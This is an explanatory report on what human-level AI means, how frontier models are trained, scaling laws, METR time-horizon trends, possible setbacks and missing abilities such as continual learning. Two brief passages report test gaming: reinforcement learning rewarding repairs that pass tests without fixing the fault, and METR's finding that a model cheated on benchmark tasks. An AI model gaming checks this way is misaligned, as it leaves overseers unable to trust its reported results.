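# Paths to human-level AI and the risk of setbacks in AI progress

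## What human-level AI means and how today's systems learn

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. Cognitive work here means anything a person could do at a desk, such as writing software, preparing accounts or planning an experiment, and excludes physical jobs. Researchers have pursued some version of this goal since the 1950s. In the 1970s and again in the 1980s, results fell short of the promises and funders withdrew, leading to periods known as "AI winters". The current boom is based on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as general-purpose assistants. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

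Experts disagree about how far these models are from human level. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

### What counts as human level

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, responded to OpenAI's release of a model named GPT-6 Astra by announcing that "AGI has arrived". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the most common name for human-level AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test.

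The phrase about economically valuable work comes from OpenAI's founding charter, and researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, use a version of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that performs most such work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition concerns only performance, so a system that waits for instructions and has no goals of its own can meet it. The RAND researchers concede that the wording doesn't specify which tasks count or how much "most" is. If it means 51%, a system could meet the definition while failing at nearly half of paid work.

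Surveys of AI researchers have set a much higher bar. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition adds physical work and a condition about price. An AI that could do all the world's desk work but could not wire a house would be human-level AI but not high-level machine intelligence.

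The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116, even though the two are almost the same event on paper, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or truck driver, may have made respondents more cautious. Some may also have pictured firms actually replacing their staff, although the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it themselves, misread the question this way when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

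Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, treats AGI as a scale rather than a single threshold. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report that Legg co-authored, similarly places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. But the median human cannot audit a bank or read an X-ray. Much of the economic value of cognitive work comes from people with years of training, so a system could reach minimal AGI and still be unable to do most well-paid jobs.

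Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reserves the word for something nearer the top of the scale. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity.

Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. However, definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. The RAND researchers found that people with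 similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### How a frontier model is made and used

Suppose a company's calendar program shows customers in Australia some meetings on the wrong day, and an engineer asks an AI system to fix it. The system can do this because it went through several stages of training, most of them finished months earlier.

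A model begins as a very large collection of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that followed, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is 1.39 when *p* is 25%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and zero when it is 100%. An automatic procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar and facts, such as that Sydney's clocks are ahead of London's, end up in the weights because they help to predict text, without anyone programming them in.

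The training text includes a lot of public code, along with bug reports and the fixes that followed. A pretrained model can therefore produce a plausible fix for the calendar, but it may not do so when asked. Online, people with the same problem often reply to a bug report, and the model may continue the engineer's message with a reply like theirs. Developers correct this by training the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

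Reinforcement learning adds trial and error. To teach a model to fix code, a developer collects thousands of broken programs, each with automatic tests that a correct repair would pass. Suppose the model generates sixteen repairs for one program and four pass. If a pass scores one point and a failure scores zero, the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

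If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so the method needs problems that the model already solves occasionally. It also needs an easy and reliable way to tell success from failure. Code and formal mathematics offer one, but choosing a new research direction does not, because success there is hard to define and slow to confirm. That example comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because the method reinforces whatever passes, it rewards a repair that satisfies the tests without fixing the fault as much as a real one.

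After training, the developer freezes the weights. Every customer uses the same weights, and nothing the model reads or writes during use changes them.

When the engineer's request arrives, a current model generates a long stretch of working before it answers. In it, the model proposes a possible cause, checks it against the code and drops it if the two do not fit. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a longer working lets a model with fixed weights do more calculation on a harder problem. Researchers call this test-time scaling. It is a different way of spending money from training a bigger model, and the customer can choose how much of it to buy for each question.

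A model that only produces text cannot open a file by itself, so developers place it inside an ordinary program that carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to what it reads next. A model set up this way is called an agent. For the calendar, the agent might search the code for everything that handles dates, write a small test that reproduces the wrong day in Sydney, confirm that the test fails, edit one function, and rerun all the tests until they pass. The engineer then reviews the change. The surrounding program can greatly affect how well the model performs. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one puzzle benchmark with a standard program and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

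The next morning the engineer finds another fault in the same calendar. The agent starts from exactly the weights it had before the first repair. It can read notes it saved to a file, or a record of the earlier session, but it has not become more skilled at this company's code, as a new employee would have. It lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills from experience after release without losing earlier ones. Under some definitions of AGI, this lack counts heavily against a model. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten domains of human cognition and put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Sarma and colleagues, who describe that work, single out long-term memory as a critical deficit.

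### What models can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, endorsed the proof the next day. In September OpenAI had released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem of that rank and 17 years to be able to wire a new house.

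People still had a part in this. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of Alpöge's own account, the search began in an easier setting, and Alpöge then directed it to another that seemed to allow two ideas to be combined. Claude proposed a key step near the end. More generally, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers as still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof ought to give people insight and that this one gives none. Their objection bears on whether a machine does a mathematician's whole job, which includes explaining results to other people, but not on whether it can find proofs.

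AI systems are nearing the maximum score on mathematics benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, which leaves little room to measure further progress. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a collection of advanced problems. In software, Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do. By November, the task length had reached about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities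 are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The same models do much worse at other things. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged not one of the designs useful. They also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks call for judgment with no answer key, which is where reinforcement learning has least to work with. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra also scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line computer tasks that come with automatic checks. (Scores on different benchmarks do not share a scale, and 57.9% on a hard one may be better than most people would manage.)

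Everyday work is messier than any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on OpenAI's internal use of its own models, and found the extrapolations 33 times too long at an 80% success rate. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because it compares an estimate with a company's records of its own work, but a gap that large is hard to explain by error alone.

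### Three kinds of setback

Progress could stall before AI reaches human level, however that is defined. A setback is a marked slowdown or reversal in AI progress that lasts a year or more. It can be a plateau, a loss of funding or a deliberate halt. In a plateau, capabilities stop improving although money and effort continue. For example, a developer might build a larger data center and train a larger model that is hardly better than the last one. In a loss of funding, lenders and shareholders pull out, perhaps while the methods are working as well as ever. A sharp fall in funding and interest that lasts several years is called an AI winter. In a deliberate halt, governments or the laboratories themselves stop work that is succeeding and still has backers.

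Sarma and colleagues group several of these causes under the heading of a new winter: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Grouping them is a problem because each cause leaves different evidence and would mean something different for the future. For instance, a shortage of chips or electricity could stall progress just as a failure of the methods would, but progress could resume once supply caught up.

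Any of the three can occur without the others. Investors might keep funding AI through a long plateau because existing models sell well. A banking crisis could cut off borrowing just as a new model sets records, and a government could forbid large training runs while test scores and share prices are rising. One can also cause another, most obviously when a plateau frightens investors.

None of them would remove existing models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, even without further growth in investment. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Much of AI's effect on the economy could therefore continue even if the best models stopped improving.

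The main views of AI's future differ on two questions. One is whether current methods (pretraining, reinforcement learning, reasoning at the time of use and agents) are enough to reach human-level AI, or something important remains to be discovered. The other is whether money, materials and permission will last long enough to find out. A person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answer to the other. For example, someone confident in the methods may still expect a crash next year.

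## The case that scaling up current methods is enough

People who think current methods can reach human-level AI accept that today's models fall short of it. They think the gap will close if developers keep using the same methods with more data, longer training and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model). Their argument starts from the history of AI research.

### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

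Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told that history in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019. For decades researchers tried to write their own understanding of a problem into their programs. Chess programmers put in what strong players know about the game, and speech researchers put in facts about words and the human vocal tract. This usually helped at first. Then computers became cheaper, and a cruder method that could use the extra calculation overtook the careful one. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sutton found the same sequence in Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that researchers should back the two general methods that keep improving as compute grows, search and learning. (Sutton has since argued that language models are a poor example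 of the lesson, because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.)

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied similar reasoning to GPT-3, which OpenAI had just announced. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, which made it 117 times larger than its predecessor, but its design was much the same. It could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern had expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

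Gwern also argues that predicting text should lead to more than imitation. A network can lower its error on sums by memorizing them, and early in training this is the easiest thing to learn. But the internet contains far more sums than a network has room to store. With enough data, a procedure for doing arithmetic takes less room than a list of answers and predicts better, so training favors the procedure. Small models and models trained on narrow data never reach this point. In some video-game experiments, systems trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels, while systems trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

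Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has held a version of this view since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argues that clever new techniques matter much less than a few ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a goal that a model can keep getting better at.

This case relies on past gains, and no known law determines whether they will continue to human level. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted results well over a limited range, and that simple ones sometimes break down.

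### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The best known dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they fitted the results with

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

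where E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. The loss is the average of −ln *p* per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would make some errors. The second term is the error that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little to learn from.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so splitting a tenfold increase in compute evenly between the two means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

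| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86. This cuts the avoidable error, meaning the loss above the floor, by 29%, although the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token rises only from about 14% to 15.5%. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable error in half.

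These constants are now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Their version raises the floor to about 1.82 and reduces the gain from the same tenfold increase to 0.05, down from 0.07. Unlike the original, it also agrees with DeepMind's two other methods on how to divide compute between size and data. In both versions, multiplying compute by a given factor removes a similar share of the avoidable error each time.

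Developers no longer follow DeepMind's recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, more than ninety times as many as that ratio recommends.

### Scaling after pretraining

Since 2024 a growing share of the extra compute has gone into other stages, partly because good new text is getting scarce. In September of that year OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its scores on a mathematics competition rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning or for reasoning at the time of use. Supporters of scaling saw this as the same pattern continuing. However, the 2022 formula covers neither use of compute, so "scaling" had come to refer to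 something with much less evidence behind it.

Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms, which do more with the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, a trend that goes back six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Algorithms need about a third of the compute they needed a year earlier to reach the same performance, which is equivalent to tripling the hardware. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain. One estimate they cite is that the gain from algorithms is sixfold a year, which would double the total.

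Growth of tenfold a year compounds to a thousandfold in three years. Under the 2022 formula, that would remove nearly two-thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable error. It isn't realistic to forecast the same rate for a decade, which would give a ten-billionfold increase, because spending that grows 2.5 times a year would end up about 9,500 times higher. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would together give growth of 4.5 times a year.

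Even that may be too high. Discussing automated AI research in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) suggests that much algorithmic progress may depend on scale, with some new methods helping only in larger training runs. If so, the three factors are not independent, and a hardware freeze would slow algorithmic progress too.

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Ability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute, but much more slowly if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only the same fixed amount of ability. Genewein and colleagues think no one can be certain which will happen.

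### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of output is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually works several times faster.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

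chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Actual results are lumpier than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

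In 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have dropped to four months in 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and 8-fold at the faster one.

The faster rate fits 2026 better. In January, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The next model reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra had raised the guess for December to over 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. That is three doublings from five hours in roughly a year, or one every four months.

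These recent numbers are rough. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's main set take people 16 hours or longer, and since May METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take more than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, so its results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

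Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doublings are not all equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally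 hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, which started well above that range.

The trend may not have to continue until agents can do tasks that take a year. Cotra points out that very long projects usually break down into shorter ones, whereas an hour of debugging does not. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did parts of it, and together they might take on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding more of it than their own part.

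### Whether lower error brings general ability

Critics can accept all the figures so far and still deny that scaling leads to human-level AI. A model that gets better at predicting web text is partly getting better at predicting gossip and the habits of particular forums, which is of little use to a scientist. Developers partly address this by choosing the data more carefully and using reinforcement learning, but the model may then improve mainly at the tasks they chose to train it on. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

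In 2025, METR compared progress across domains, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth outside software, from very different starting levels. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to software, but the data were weaker than for software, and most of the tasks also had clear measures of success.

The critics' strongest evidence comes from work inside the laboratories. Naam found that extrapolations from benchmarks were 41 times too long at Google, an even larger gap than at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolation to September gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, while the comparable figure for OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes. The OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

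Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so a job that takes them two hours might take an employee much less. AI is also getting better at real work. Even Naam's figures show some growth, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents as speeding up AI research, though their performance remains uneven. These gains support the scaling view that current methods are moving toward human-level work, but the remaining gap suggests that it is further off than the benchmarks indicate.

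### Sudden abilities

Some supporters of scaling expect abilities that are missing today to appear once models are large enough. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, is the best-known evidence for this idea. It lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

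Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score seems to jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tasks used just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

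This explains many of the published examples, but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother metrics. And even where an all-or-nothing score does explain the jump, the jump can still be one in usefulness, because a bank has no use for a sum with only four of its five digits correct.

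Smooth improvement in abilities would both help and weaken the case for scaling. Researchers could forecast abilities from smaller models, but they would have less reason to hope that an ability with no sign of progress today will appear in the next model. They also can't tell from a forecast of the loss alone which tasks have thresholds, or where those thresholds are.

### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws describe diminishing returns. In the table above, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07, and the second, which is ten times as large, lowers it by 0.05. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns to reinforcement learning are worse. He estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that raising the model's competition score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute through longer reasoning, but about 10,000 times more through reinforcement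 learning.

This hardly mattered early on, because reinforcement learning used such a small part of the training budget that developers could multiply it many times over without raising the total much. Ord thinks that this period was nearly over by late 2025, and that another increase of the same size would be impossibly expensive. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues give another reason for doubt in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The curves they fitted to their experiments level off at a ceiling that more compute alone does not raise. But the height of the ceiling depended on the training recipe, so better recipes can raise it.

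The pessimists had early support. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, along with a big increase in reinforcement learning, had brought no very large jumps. An eight-hour time horizon had seemed possible by then, but GPT-5's was little more than two hours. Even so, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024.

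Supporters of scaling reply that the cost of a fixed gain keeps falling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a step that needs 100 times more of it takes two years. They can also point out that time horizons grew at least as fast in 2026 as in 2025, after the period of low-cost gains should have ended. That is evidence that returns had not already collapsed, but it does not show that raw scale was responsible, since better training methods and AI's help with research may have contributed much of the gain.

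### Results that would count against the view

One disappointing model would not refute the scaling view, since large training runs can fail because of software faults or badly chosen data. A run that a company cancels for lack of money provides no evidence about the methods. Testing the view requires at least two laboratories to train models with about ten times the effective compute of their predecessors and to find no software or data faults in those runs.

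If the pretraining loss then came out well above the forecast, the best-supported part of the case would be wrong. The case could also fail less obviously, if the loss fell as forecast but abilities did not improve. Since 2019 the time horizon has grown between three and eight times a year, alongside roughly tenfold growth in effective compute. If the new models' horizon were only one and a half times that of the old ones, on unpublished tasks that METR had timed people doing, scaling would no longer be improving abilities as its supporters expect.

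The strongest evidence against the case for scaling would be if scores in code and mathematics kept rising but work without an answer key did not improve. So far that work has improved a little. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models' attempts to design new AI tests as "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". If models were still at the borderline after a tenfold increase in effective compute, the case for scaling would apply only to fields where a program can check the answer. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

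## The case that a few abilities are still missing

Some researchers accept most of the evidence for scaling but expect larger versions of today's models to stop short of human level. They think these models are the right base but lack a few specific abilities, mainly continual learning, durable memory, learning from few examples and reliability over long tasks. (Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton go further and want a different kind of system.) Demis Hassabis expects AGI within about three years and thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If none are missing, better versions of the known methods should be enough.

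### What the models lack

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument about continual learning in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to do routine work for the podcast, such as cleaning up transcripts. They did it passably but didn't improve with practice as a human assistant would. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once, make a mistake and leave. The next student reads notes on what went wrong, but nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes were.

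In December 2025 Patel added that the laboratories were paying a great deal to train models in advance on particular tools, such as web browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if they expected models to learn to use such tools on the job soon. Patel predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that models would take another five to ten years to match people at it.

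Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, attributes the models' uneven memory to how much they store per token. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room in the weights for about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. As a result, a model has a detailed grasp of its prompt but only a hazy memory of its training. Karpathy suggested in October 2025 that people, unlike models, may turn the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep.

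Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, sees poor generalization as the deeper problem. In November 2025 he said that the field had gone through an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling since then, and was now returning to research with much bigger computers. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each maneuver. Evolution may have given people a head start at seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those are too recent for evolution to have helped much. People also learn language from far less data than models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on that little text. Llama 3's training data was more than 100,000 times as large.

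However, models have recently become much better at learning from a few tries in a new setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, where the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on levels it completed. This weakens Sutskever's argument as it applies to small puzzles. It doesn't show that a model can learn a profession from a few examples, or that it could manage with less training beforehand.

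Reliability is a separate problem, because small error rates add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, calls the slow climb from 90% to 99% to 99.9% a "march of nines", in which each extra nine takes about as much work as the one before.

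The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. Toby Ord pointed out that if an agent fails at a constant rate per hour, the task length it can manage 99% of the time is about one-seventieth of the length it can manage half the time. A 40-hour time horizon at 50% reliability would shrink to about 35 minutes at 99%. This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes, but agents don't always do so. Sutskever described a familiar case in which a model fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second and brings back the first.

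Karpathy has since become more optimistic about agents. In October 2025 he found coding agents of little use on an unusual project and thought it would take a decade to make agents work properly. In January 2026 he reported that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He changed his mind about how useful the models are, but they could become that useful without continual learning.

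Dario Amodei doubts that the lack of continual learning is a real barrier. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that broad training and a prompt of a million tokens might provide most of what continual learning would. A million tokens is about what a person could read in several days. If that is enough to learn a job, AI would not need a new method for continual learning.

### An ability-by-ability score

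*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, quantifies complaints like these. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns ten points to each of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
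| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it after the session ends. They scored a little better on retrieval, since they can recall what they learned in training, but they lost points for making things up.

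Weighting every ability equally makes the total score look better than it should. A model with full marks on everything except storage would score 90%, yet it would remember nothing from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model very long prompts or a search tool.

The newest model scored is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later models would almost certainly score higher on reasoning, but their storage score would depend on whether notes saved in a file count as memory.

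### How learning one task erases another

The obvious way to give a model lasting memory is to keep training it after release, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an older skill. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight, then adds the results.

1. In task A, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until each is 1. The output is then 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct.
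2. In task B, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. The second weight has no effect here, because the model multiplies it by zero, so training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The output is now correct for task B.
3. Back on task A, the model gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. It has forgotten task A.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve them, but training on task B alone provides no signal to change the second weight. In a large model, the same thing happens across billions of weights, each of which contributes to many skills.

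A learner has to change enough to acquire new skills but not so much that it loses old ones, a tension known as the stability–plasticity trade-off. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how language models handle it. In one set of experiments it describes, models with 1 to 7 billion parameters got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension as researchers trained them on new instructions, and the larger models forgot more. Some apparent forgetting is reversible, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples the model didn't produce, probably because the model learns from its own attempts and drifts less from its earlier behavior.

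The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Alternating between tasks A and B would bring the two weights to 3 and −1. Hou and colleagues cite work on models of up to 10 billion parameters in which replaying a small share of old text and carefully adjusting the learning rate kept the loss of earlier knowledge close to negligible.

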